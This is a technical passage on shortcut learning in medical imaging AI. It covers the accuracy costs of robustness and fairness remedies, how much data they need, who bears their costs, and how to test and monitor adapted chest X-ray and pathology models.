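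## What robustness costs in accuracy and data

A model that stops using a cue loses whatever accuracy the cue added. The size of that loss depends on where the model is used, as the example of 1,000 patients with and without drains shows.

### The break-even point

Let $p$ be the share of patients whose drain status agrees with their disease status. The rule that follows the drain is right for exactly these patients, so its accuracy is $p$. The rule that follows the true sign is right 80% of the time, whatever $p$ is. Switching from the drain to the sign therefore changes accuracy by

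$$0.80 - p$$

| Hospital | $p$ | Drain rule | Sign rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 90% | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
| Break-even | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Drains say nothing about disease | 50% | 50% | 80% | +30 points |

If a model will serve both the first and last of these hospitals, the sign rule gives higher average accuracy unless more than three quarters of the patients come from the first.

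The calculation assumes that the sign is equally accurate everywhere. If a new scanner lowered the sign's accuracy to 65%, the break-even point would also fall to 65%, and the gain where drains are uninformative would shrink to 15 points.

It also assumes that a model uses only one feature, although real models combine them. The assumption makes no difference at the training hospital, because the drain outweighs the sign whenever they disagree. At a hospital where $p$ is below 80%, the best predictor trained on local data would follow the sign instead, so ignoring the drain would not reduce accuracy. The model would still rank patients somewhat less well. When $p$ is 70%, the AUROC is 0.86 with both features and 0.80 with the sign alone.

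Finally, the calculation counts all errors equally. At the training hospital, the drain rule misses 50 untreated pneumothoraces and makes 50 other errors, while the sign rule misses 10 and makes 190 others. If missing an untreated pneumothorax does more than 3.5 times as much harm as any other error, the sign rule is better even there.

Ye and colleagues call the trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy irreconcilable. In this example, the trade-off exists only if the average is taken over patients like those in the training data and if missing an untreated patient counts about as much as a false alarm.

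### When no trade-off appears

Some studies report no loss of accuracy from a remedy, often because the cue was already useless in the test data. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added artificial cues, such as a small square, to CheXpert films so that the cue perfectly predicted pneumothorax. They first trained a "teacher" network on a fifth of the films, without the cue. They then trained a "student" on the remaining films, with the cue, and penalised differences between its predictions and the teacher's at several depths in the network. The table gives the AUROC of a small network, ResNet-18, when the cue was a square in a fixed place.

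| Test films | Ordinary training | Student with teacher | Trained on films without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square equally common in ill and well | 0.533 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| No square | 0.599 | 0.749 | 0.754 |
| Another hospital, no square | 0.548 | 0.759 | 0.737 |

The student outperforms ordinary training in every row, but in none of them does the square help to find the disease. A loss of accuracy would appear at a hospital where the square did help. With ordinary training, the share of ill patients detected differed by 100 percentage points between those with the square and those without it, so the network must have found every ill patient with a square and missed every one without. If all ill patients had squares, ordinary training would detect every one of them, and no remedy could detect more.

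A trade-off can also disappear if the remedy makes the model better at detecting the disease. If the sign's accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, the robust model would be more accurate even at the training hospital. This may be why the outlines that Saab and colleagues used improved both the overall and the misaligned AUROC.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes another remedy with no apparent drawback. The team made the direction of the X-ray beam correlate with pleural effusion, then added edited copies of the training films showing how each would have looked from the other direction. This reduced the classifier's reliance on beam direction without making it worse at detecting effusions. They measured reliance with a different image generator from the one that made the training copies, so the classifier could not score well just by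 learning peculiarities of the first generator's images.

A model's overall score can stay the same while its performance gets worse in other ways. For example, the DenseNet lost much of its AUROC on aligned cases after recalibration, and some of the encoders adapted with SPECTRA became less well calibrated or worse at distinguishing cancer types.

### Fairness tuned at one hospital and tested at others

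*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the SubpopBench group, is the largest study of these costs across hospitals. The researchers treated age, race and sex as possible shortcuts. They started from DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on everyday photographs and trained 3,456 of them on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods, with many settings for each. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the rate of the more dangerous error, which was missing a disease or calling an ill patient healthy.

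When models were tested on data from the hospital that supplied their training data, ordinary training left a gap of 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults in the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with about the same AUROC. But in recognising X-rays with no abnormal finding, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, as well as lower average precision and F1 scores.

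The team then tested the models on five outside datasets. Models with a high AUROC at the training hospital generally had a high AUROC on the outside data, but fairness transferred unreliably. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap at the training hospital and the gap on outside data ranged from 0.98 (effusion and age) to −0.50 (pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race). It was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three more. A developer who accepts trade-offs to make a model fairer at the training hospital could therefore lose that fairness when the model is used elsewhere.

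For example, a model trained on CheXpert misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Nothing in the CheXpert data would have revealed this uneven increase in advance.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways to choose a model using home data alone. Choosing the model whose representation encoded the least information about the attribute gave smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap at home. This is possibly because a model can equalise error rates at home by using the attribute to offset some other difference between the groups, and that offset is wrong elsewhere. The extremely small p-values for this comparison seem to come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples per criterion. Since the analyst chooses the number of resamples, those p-values are a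 poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine public foundation-model encoders, which were kept frozen, and used one decision threshold for all patients. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. However, false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was typically 12 false alarms per 100 unaffected films at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

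This suggests a remedy that may take less work than retraining. If one group's scores are simply higher overall, a separate threshold for that group would remove much of the gap. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining thresholds first but did not test whether changing them works. Using a patient's race to set a threshold also raises legal and ethical objections. The finding also does not rule out a shortcut, because a model that added a constant to the score of everyone in a group would produce this pattern. And the test for AUROC was not very sensitive. At the first hospital, a typical classifier needed a difference of about 0.08 to reach significance, even before correction for the number of tests.

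In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when demographic information is removed. They used LEACE, a method that changes a representation so that a linear classifier can no longer read a chosen attribute from it, to erase age, race and sex together. They then trained small networks on the edited representations to classify CheXpert X-rays. AUROC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. Before erasure, the BiomedCLIP model called ill patients under 40 healthy more often than ill patients in the reference age group, by 16.7 percentage points. Erasure cut this gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap shrank only from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

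Robustness required little sacrifice, but the test patients came from the same collection as the training patients. The initial pattern of gaps was different on ChestX-ray14, so Askari and Golnari did not pool the two datasets. Neither they nor Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the central experiment of 2024 with a foundation model, tuning its fairness at one hospital and measuring it at others.

### Finding enough untreated patients

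Most remedies need misaligned cases for training or for choosing settings, and any convincing test needs them too. Two hundred pneumothoraces without drains would be a reasonable target for the test. A model that detected 90% of them would have a lower confidence bound of about 86%, just enough to meet the 85% limit in the illustrative specification.

The counts that Pedersen and colleagues give for ChestX-ray14 show how much searching this takes. In their training set, 3.1% of the films show a pneumothorax. In the test set, 973 of the 2,665 films with a pneumothorax have no drain, or 36.5%. If both shares hold in a new archive, the number of films to screen is

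$$\frac{200}{0.031 \times 0.365} \approx 17{,}700$$

At 30 seconds a film, this would take a radiologist about 150 hours.

The estimate depends on how common pneumothorax is in the films. It is more than three times as common in the test set, at 10.4%, and at that rate about 5,300 films would be enough. If the archive already has disease labels, someone has to check only the films labelled with pneumothorax for drains, and about 550 of those would yield 200 without one. Checking them would take under five hours at the same speed, plus the time to correct wrong disease labels. In ChestX-ray14, software extracted those labels from the radiology reports.

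Two hundred films can also come from fewer than 200 patients. ChestX-ray14 has more than three films per patient on average, and repeated films of one collapsed lung add little new information. A developer should therefore count patients, which may mean screening more films. It is harder to estimate the effort needed to collect the other misaligned group, well patients with drains, because their automatic drain labels are so unreliable.

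### How performance changes with the number of labels

Ideally, developers would know how much each additional misaligned case raises worst-group accuracy. No published study seems to have measured this for cue labels in an adapted medical foundation model, but several have measured something similar.

Boland and colleagues trained their teacher on 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. The student's accuracy and its resistance to the cue both improved steadily as the teacher received more data. Even with the smallest training set of skin images, 56 in all, the teacher substantially reduced the student's bias compared with ordinary training. However, the cues were artificial, so the team could guarantee that the teacher's images didn't contain them. With naturally occurring cues, someone would first have to find images without them, and 56 such images might not cover all the ways the disease can look.

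The group-balance experiments by Hill and colleagues come close to producing such a curve, though not on medical data. With total data held constant, worst-group accuracy closely followed the ratio of minority to majority cases, and retraining only the head at a given ratio worked about as well as training the whole network at that ratio from the start. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) had earlier varied the share of worst-group cases similarly.

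Studies of medical foundation models usually vary the number of disease labels instead. *AutoAdapt* (2026) tested a system that chose how to adapt a clinical model using data from 1 to 32 patients with the outcome of interest. With one such patient, the system kept the pretrained default. With four or more, it beat both fixed methods it was compared with, and with 32 its average AUROC was 0.747. The choice of method still varied with which patients were in the sample.

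*A Few Cases Are All You Need* (2026) adapted the segmentation model MedSAM3 with LoRA to outline organs. Going from one annotated case to five raised the average overlap score by 10.6% on CT and 24.2% on MRI. Going from five to ten added only 4.4% and 3.5%. An average can level off while the model still does badly on a rare group, so these results don't show that ten cases are enough to remove a shortcut. Ten cases drawn at random from the invented training hospital would include only one misaligned patient on average.

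*MEDebiaser* (2025) addresses shortcuts more directly, because its users marked the regions of chest films that a classifier should attend to. Fine-tuning on more than 50 annotated films gave better precision and AUC than fine-tuning on 50. However, the classifier was a DenseNet pretrained on everyday photographs rather than medical images, and testing only two or three set sizes shows little about how performance changes with the amount of annotated data.

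A developer can produce the missing curve with a frozen encoder, since training a head takes little time. The developer would train heads with 25, 50, 100 and 200 misaligned cases, keeping the total number of training cases constant, repeat each size with several random draws, and plot accuracy in every group. If accuracy in the worst group is still improving at 200, more screening is probably worth paying for. If it has levelled off at a poor score, the problem is more likely to be the encoder or the labels.

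### Who bears the cost

Average accuracy doesn't show which patients benefit and which are harmed. When the model at the invented training hospital switches from the drain to the sign, it classifies 80 more of the 100 misaligned patients correctly and 180 fewer of the 900 aligned ones. Of those 180 new errors, 90 are missed pneumothoraces in patients who already have a drain, so doctors know about them. The other 90 are false alarms in healthy people without drains. Most of the burden falls on these healthy people, who undergo unnecessary follow-up so that the model can find 40 more untreated patients.

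Robustness methods can also put a group at an unintended disadvantage. Before Askari and Golnari erased demographic information from BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 or over were 2.7 percentage points less likely than the reference group to be wrongly called healthy. Afterwards they were 3.5 points more likely. The gaps for younger patients shrank, so a report on those alone would have missed this. Because the gap is relative, the change could reflect more errors among the oldest patients, fewer in the reference group, or both.

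Equalising a model's performance across groups sometimes helps nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for reducing a better-served group's performance solely to narrow a gap. It points out that the most accurate way to equalise detection rates usually raises the rate in the worse-served group and lowers it in the better-served one. Only the increase helps patients, and the reweighted glaucoma model is a small example of the decrease.

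*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of a model that works worse for children than for adults. The remedy should improve care for children, for instance with more data from them, and leave adults' care unchanged. The paper recommends reporting the average and every group's performance, including the advantaged groups, because neither the gap between groups nor the worst group's score reveals levelling down, which means narrowing the gap by making the model worse for advantaged groups.

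A hospital knows which patients are children, so it can keep using the better model for adults while it improves the one for children. In the drain example, it can't keep the drain rule for aligned patients only, because it would need to know who is ill to know who is aligned. Dropping the rule therefore loses some accuracy among aligned patients unless the model gets better at reading lungs.

### Keeping a cue that works locally

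A hospital whose $p$ stays at 90% might object, with some justification, to giving up ten points of accuracy for the benefit of other hospitals. Ye and colleagues ask whether eliminating spurious correlations is always a good strategy, since these correlations can provide useful context. Yang and colleagues note that some demographic variables are causes of disease, as sex is for breast cancer. They would match the model's reliance on such a variable to its true causal effect, and let those who deploy the model decide about less direct links.

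The case against keeping the cue is that $p$ depends on clinical practice, which can change while the model stays the same. If doctors began leaving more small pneumothoraces to heal without drains, $p$ would fall and the model would miss those patients. A single figure for a hospital can also obscure differences between departments, such as 90% on a treatment ward and 50% in the emergency department. Even where the drain is an accurate cue, it is the wrong evidence for deciding whose film a radiologist reads first.

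A reasonable compromise is to keep the cue out of the image model and add it afterwards as a separate, visible step. In the example, a patient with the sign has a risk of 80%, or odds of 4. On the ward where $p$ is 90%, a drain multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p) = 9$, which gives a risk of 97%. If $p$ falls to 70%, the multiplier falls to 2.3 and the risk to 90%. The hospital can then update one number instead of retraining the model, and it can skip the step when ordering the reading queue.

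This works only if the hospital records drains reliably and re-estimates $p$ for each ward. The image model must also ignore the drain, or the final score will count it twice.

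## Testing the adapted model before and after release

By the time a developer settles on a model, its validation results have influenced too many choices to be a fair test. A fair test needs data from new patients. It also needs several steps, because a model that relies on a shortcut can pass any single step.

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test set balanced across groups | Accuracy for each combination of cue and disease | Why one group does worse |
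| Paired tests that change only the cue | Whether the cue affects predictions | Cues that nobody thought to change |
| Unseen hospitals | Whether performance survives a real change of patients, equipment and staff | Shortcuts that also work there |
| Monitoring after release | Whether performance lasts | Failures in rare groups, until enough cases accumulate |

Testing on data from unseen hospitals comes third because the data can be used for only one test. A developer who changes the model in response to the result needs new data for the next test.

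### A balanced set and its size

On a test set with equal numbers of patients in all four groups, the drain rule is no better than guessing. The developer can also use the results to estimate accuracy at any hospital where the proportions are known. If $a_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$ and $s_g$ is that group's share of the hospital's patients,

$$\text{accuracy at the hospital} = \sum_g s_g\, a_g$$

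This weighting assumes that patients within a group are alike in both places. Checking calibration requires the same weights, because a balanced test set has an artificial disease rate.

The size of each group determines how much the result means. If the true accuracy in a group of $n$ patients is $p$, about 95% of measured results fall within

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model detects 80% of 50 ill patients (its sensitivity), the interval around that figure is 11 points either way, so the true sensitivity could be 70% or 90%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way requires 246 ill patients.

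| Patients in each group | 95% interval around 80% | Average of the lowest result among four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | 74.2% |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 75.9% |
| 246 | ±5.0 points | 77.4% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 78.7% |

The last column describes a model that is exactly 80% accurate in all four groups. A developer who reports only the worst group will usually report less than 80%, because the lowest result is usually one that chance has pushed down. If there are two groups, and each measured accuracy is equally likely to be 75% or 85%, the lower figure is 85% only when both are. That happens a quarter of the time, so the lower figure averages 77.5%. With ten groups of 50 patients each, the lowest result averages about 71%, so the same model looks worse because the developer tested more groups. Reporting every group's accuracy with its interval avoids this. The developer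 can also identify the worst group on half of the test patients and measure its accuracy on the other half.

AUROC needs large groups too. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_1$ ill and $n_0$ well patients:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. With 25 patients of each kind and an AUROC of 0.73, the standard error is 0.072, so the 95% interval is about 0.14 either way.

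The AUROCs that Kina and Petersen report come from groups of this size. The DenseNet's misaligned AUROC of 0.73 after recalibration could therefore be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.87, although the gain from 0.23 is far too large to be due to chance. The paper gives a much smaller spread of 0.017 for the uncorrected figure, but this measures variation between ten training runs tested on the same films, so it doesn't show how the result would change with other patients. The ranking of the better remedies is uncertain, although comparing them on the same films removes some of the noise. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either way would require about 193 patients in each of the two groups.

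### The same slide on several scanners

Paired tests can work with fewer patients because each patient serves as their own comparison. If changing the cue flips none of 100 decisions, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the flip rate is just under 3%, which meets the limit in the illustrative specification. A single flip raises the bound to about 4.7%.

Pathology allows the cleanest paired comparisons because the same slide can be scanned on several machines. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners, with one slide per patient, all from one Stockholm hospital. They trained classifiers on a public US collection, using 14 frozen encoders, and predicted tumour grade and three routine markers from each scan. AUROC was mostly similar across scanners, though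 grading tended to be worse on one of them. But the predicted probabilities shifted systematically with the scanner.

Such a shift can change decisions without changing how patients rank by predicted risk. If a new scanner multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 1.5, a patient whose predicted risk was 45% on the old scanner gets 55% on the new one and crosses a 50% threshold.

To measure how often decisions agreed, Thiringer and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $P$ for the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

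$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The agreement score between scanners ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the encoder and task. For a model that called half of all slides positive, these scores would correspond to giving the same answer on scans from two scanners for 70% and 92.5% of slides, respectively. Agreement does not measure accuracy. The encoder trained on everyday photographs had fairly high agreement for HER2, a marker that was positive in only 8.8% of patients, but predicted it poorly. Thiringer and colleagues suggest that it mostly gave the majority answer, which was negative.

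*UWarp* (2025) aligned scans of the same tissue from five scanners and found that predictions varied more between scanners for small patches than for whole slides, because pooling the patches evens out local disagreements. A developer who shows doctors a map of suspicious areas should therefore test the map as well as the slide's overall score.

### Hiding the region that shows the disease

In a masking test, the tester covers the part of the image that a doctor would need and checks whether the model can still make the diagnosis. The tester doesn't have to name a spurious cue to do this.

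Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, used 93,203 chest films from PadChest to test whether a model could detect disease without seeing the lungs. They retrained the last block and head of a DenseNet-121, with separate versions for full images, images without lungs and images with only lungs. Even when a black rectangle covered the lungs in both training and testing, the AUROC for every disease was at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored lower, with 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for pleural effusion, so the masked films contained other useful cues too. A radiology resident who looked at masked films found only 2 of 35 cases of disease, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

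The version trained on full images also did better on films with the lungs masked out than on films showing only the lungs. This is strong evidence that useful cues lie outside the lungs, but weaker evidence of what the model relies on in an ordinary film. It was not trained on either kind of masked image, and a mask that follows the lungs closely leaves their outline visible and can miss some of the fluid around them.

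A masking test that gives the expected result can still miss a spurious cue inside the region assumed to be relevant. For glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, covering the optic disc lowered the AUROC to near chance, as it should. But when the team enlarged the visible area around the disc only in images of patients with glaucoma, the AUROC of the model trained on discs rose to 1.0. They concluded that the model responds to disc size, which is not in itself a sign of the disease. The larger opening also showed more surrounding tissue, which could explain some of the effect. Either way, the masking test had missed a possible cue, and it would also miss a chest drain lying over the lung.

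### Adding or removing the cue in generated images

Hospitals can't keep re-imaging patients to obtain pairs of chest films, so researchers edit existing films. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes a typical design. It starts with a test set in which the cue, such as a pacemaker or drain, is unrelated to the disease. The tester uses an image generator to add or remove the cue, then measures how much the classifier's confidence changes.

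Such edits can reveal a shortcut that ordinary testing misses. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* trained ten classifiers with increasingly strong correlations between beam direction and pleural effusion. Reversing the beam direction in generated copies changed 11% of predictions for the classifier trained without this correlation and 47% for the one trained with the strongest. The AUROC on real films was between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten.

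The 11% also suggests a weakness in the method, because that classifier had no added correlation to learn. The generator may have changed more than the beam direction. A separate network checked the edits and classified only 73% of the films as still having their original effusion status. Some of the discrepancies may be that network's own errors, but if the edit did add or remove fluid, a good classifier should change its answer. A failed edit causes the opposite error by making a classifier that relies on the cue look robust. When the team used the generator to add or remove medical devices, about 73% of the edits succeeded.

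Other generators have similar side effects. In *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026), existing methods for adding signs of fluid in the lungs also changed the patient's apparent age and race. A radiologist's check can't rule this out, because a realistic image may still contain the wrong change. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. The ratings were broadly similar, but the researchers still chose not to compare the classifier's predictions on matched pairs because they considered the results too hard to interpret.

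Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, ran a more demanding check, comparing images generated to simulate a change of scanner with real films from the other scanner. Across 18 pneumonia classifiers, the changes in performance predicted from these images had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual changes, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simple alterations, such as changes in brightness or sharpness. For mammograms, the correlation was 0.69, and the generated images underestimated some of the losses in performance.

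The figure of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because half of the classifiers moved from scanner A to scanner B and got worse, while the other half moved the opposite way and improved. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, was only 0.49. Separating the nine classifiers that got worse from the nine that improved would put 81 of the 153 pairs in the right order, which gives a tau of 0.53 on average even if the order within each half is random. The test apparently predicted which change of scanner would do harm, but not which classifier it would harm most. Training the generator also requires images from the new scanner, although these don't need disease labels.

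Some edits require no generator. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped the "left" and "right" markers between films of patients with and without COVID-19. A marker typical of the COVID-19 films raised the predicted odds of disease. Swapping markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size, which served as a control. Every paired test should include such a control, because any edit can slightly change a model's prediction. If the test erases a drain, the control could be to erase a similar strip of the image where there is no tube.

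### Varying how strongly the model encodes a cue

Testers cannot edit a patient's age out of an X-ray as cleanly as they can a marker, and age can be a legitimate guide to disease. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) alter the model instead of the image. They train it to detect a disease while a second head predicts the patient's age. By changing the strength and sign of the second head's training signal, they produce a family of models that encode age more or less strongly. If error rates differ more between ages as the encoding gets stronger, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.

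For pleural effusion on ChestX-ray14, the team trained 125 models on each of three versions of the data. The rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the unfairness of the diagnosis was −0.22 on the original data and −0.67 on data with an exaggerated link between age and disease. On data balanced by age, the correlation was not significant. A larger error means weaker encoding of age, so the negative correlations mean that models that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair.

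The experiment also gives some of the clearest evidence that encoding an attribute is different from relying on it. Among models that encoded age about equally well, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the exaggerated data.

For acne, the method found no clear shortcut, even though patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those without it and the model was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients. Brown and colleagues suggest that the disease may look different at different ages or that the labels may be worse. But the correlation was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut for effusion. The two results fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is weak grounds for opposite conclusions. The team also warns that small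 subgroups can make the test misleading, and that the test detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does.

Training 125 models takes a lot of computation, and the method as described changes the encoder. With a frozen encoder, a developer can instead remove the cue's directions from the representation and retrain the head. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) did this for white blood cell classifiers. Removing three directions that distinguished the scanners raised the average F1 score on other scanners by 0.063 without lowering it on the original scanner. The gain was 0.145 for a small encoder trained on everyday photographs and almost zero for BiomedCLIP. The overlap between scanner and cell-type directions did not predict how badly an encoder would do on new data, so a developer has to test the encoder itself.

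### Why another hospital may not reveal the shortcut

Testing at an unseen hospital exposes a model to differences that nobody thought to simulate. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%) of the 705 adaptation studies they reviewed. More such tests would help, but they reveal a shortcut only if it stops working at the new hospital.

DeGrave and colleagues built COVID-19 detectors by fine-tuning networks pretrained on everyday photographs. They used two collections of chest X-rays. In the first, the COVID-19 films came from journal articles and websites, while the others came from a single US hospital. In the second, both kinds came from one region of Spain. Networks trained on the first collection lost half of their predictive performance on the second, and those trained on the second also did well on films from their own collection but badly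 on outside films. Simpler networks had the same problem. The original networks still had it when the team limited the COVID-19 films to those on which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so differences in how the collections defined COVID-19 did not explain the loss.

The external test exposed shortcuts that differed between the collections, but it may have missed those that worked in both. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and differences in how patients were positioned also carried over. If more men than women have the disease in both collections, a network that recognises sex will do better than chance in both without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the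 remaining performance depended on sex, beam direction or position.

The same could happen with drains. If drain and disease agree in 85% of patients at an outside hospital instead of 90%, the drain rule loses only five points of accuracy and is still more accurate than the sign rule. A developer would probably call this successful external validation. The developer should therefore count patients by cue and disease at each candidate hospital before choosing one, and look for a hospital where the two are linked weakly or in reverse. An emergency department may be more informative than a second treatment ward. The developer should also report the results from the outside hospital by group.

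*Augmenting the Pathology Lab* (2019) is a good example of such a test. The team adapted a slide classifier to three outside laboratories, each with a different make of scanner. At each one they used about 500 slides for tuning, all older than the test slides, and kept each patient's slides together. They then fixed every setting and ran the system once on about 4,500 new slides per laboratory. This tests a locally tuned model, so a developer who plans to sell the model without local tuning has to test it without that step.

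### Errors that make results look too good

Leakage and small test sets are the main sources of over-optimistic results in medical imaging, according to a review cited by *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026). Leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model or its developer before the test.

Choosing settings by their benchmark scores is the mildest form of tuning to the benchmark, but it can still inflate the reported result. The SPECTRA team, for example, used the robustness index to choose its checkpoints. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that are all 80% accurate and tests each on 50 patients. If the settings' errors were independent, the best score would average about 91%. Settings tested on the same patients tend to make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but seldom zero.

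Patients can also end up in both the training and the test set. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in benchmarks where models answer questions about pathology slides. They compared the slides' barcodes from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which identify the patient and the contributing institution. In one benchmark, WSI-Bench, 83.1% of the test patients also appeared in the training set. Another, WSI-VQA, had no patients in common, but all of its test patients came from institutions that also supplied training patients. A model tested on WSI-VQA can't rely on having seen a patient before, but it can still use the institution's stain and scanner. Paired scans of a specimen also need to stay in one split, as in Carloni and colleagues' study, because otherwise a model could train on one scan and be tested on another.

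Overlap with the pretraining data is harder to find, because developers of pretrained models often don't publish what they used. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) looked for indirect signs of overlap in four models and three benchmarks. One of its tests checks whether a model predicts the questions better in their published order than in a shuffled one, as it might if it had been trained on the published file. Two of the 12 model-benchmark pairs gave a significant result, but the study attributed the one for PathVQA to the way that benchmark groups questions by slide, rather than to prior exposure. It also found that images in another benchmark closely resembled, but did not exactly match, images in collections drawn from medical articles. Testing on films taken after the pretrained model's release is safer than relying on these indirect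 signs.

Wrong cue labels can hide a shortcut in a test, as in an audit, so the cue labels in the test set also need checking by hand.

### Monitoring and retesting

The most direct check after release is to keep measuring accuracy in each group, but this is slow. At the ChestX-ray14 proportions used earlier to estimate screening effort, a hospital that takes 10,000 chest films a year would see about 113 untreated pneumothoraces. It would need more than five months to measure sensitivity to within 11 percentage points, and over two years to measure it to within 5.

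Simple counts of alerts or drains are faster but can miss the failure. Suppose doctors in the four-group example change when they insert drains, so that drain and disease agree in 70% of patients instead of 90%. If half of the patients are still ill and half still have drains, a model that follows the drain flags as many people as before, but its accuracy falls by 20 points. The hospital therefore has to count how often drains and confirmed diagnoses occur together. Some radiologists may defer to the model's output if they can see it when confirming diagnoses, so radiologists need to read a random sample of films without it.

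Since waiting for errors is slow, known changes should trigger a new test in advance.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New scanner model, or new image-processing software | In pathology, about 100 stored slides on the old and new set-ups, comparing decisions and probabilities. In radiology, accuracy and calibration on new patients |
| Second machine of a model already in use | A smaller paired check |
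| New treatment practice, such as leaving more small pneumothoraces undrained | The table of cue against disease, then accuracy in each group on recent patients |
| New ward or hospital | Accuracy in each group, calibration and the decision threshold |
| New pretrained model, or any further training | The whole plan, including paired tests and unseen hospitals |
| Newly discovered cue | Labels for that cue in the test set, then group and paired tests |

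The results of Thiringer and colleagues support treating a new scanner model differently from a second machine of the same model. Two of their five scanners were the same model, and predictions on slides from these two agreed almost perfectly. However, the encoder Virchow represented slides from the two machines slightly differently, so a short check of a second machine is still worthwhile.

They also found that newer or larger encoders were not reliably more robust. UNI2-h did not consistently improve on UNI, and Virchow2 was at least as sensitive to the scanner as Virchow. A hospital that receives an upgraded encoder therefore can't rely on the old test results, even if the training data for the head are unchanged. It also can't rely on them for an encoder adapted to resist scanner differences, because that adaptation can worsen calibration.

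Each retest on the same data also makes those data less independent as a test. If the developer rejects three updates and releases the fourth because it did best on the same 1,000 patients, the developer has used those patients as a tuning set. The hospital can prevent this by setting aside some new patients' records every month, labelling the cues and diagnoses in them, and not using them until the next change to the model.
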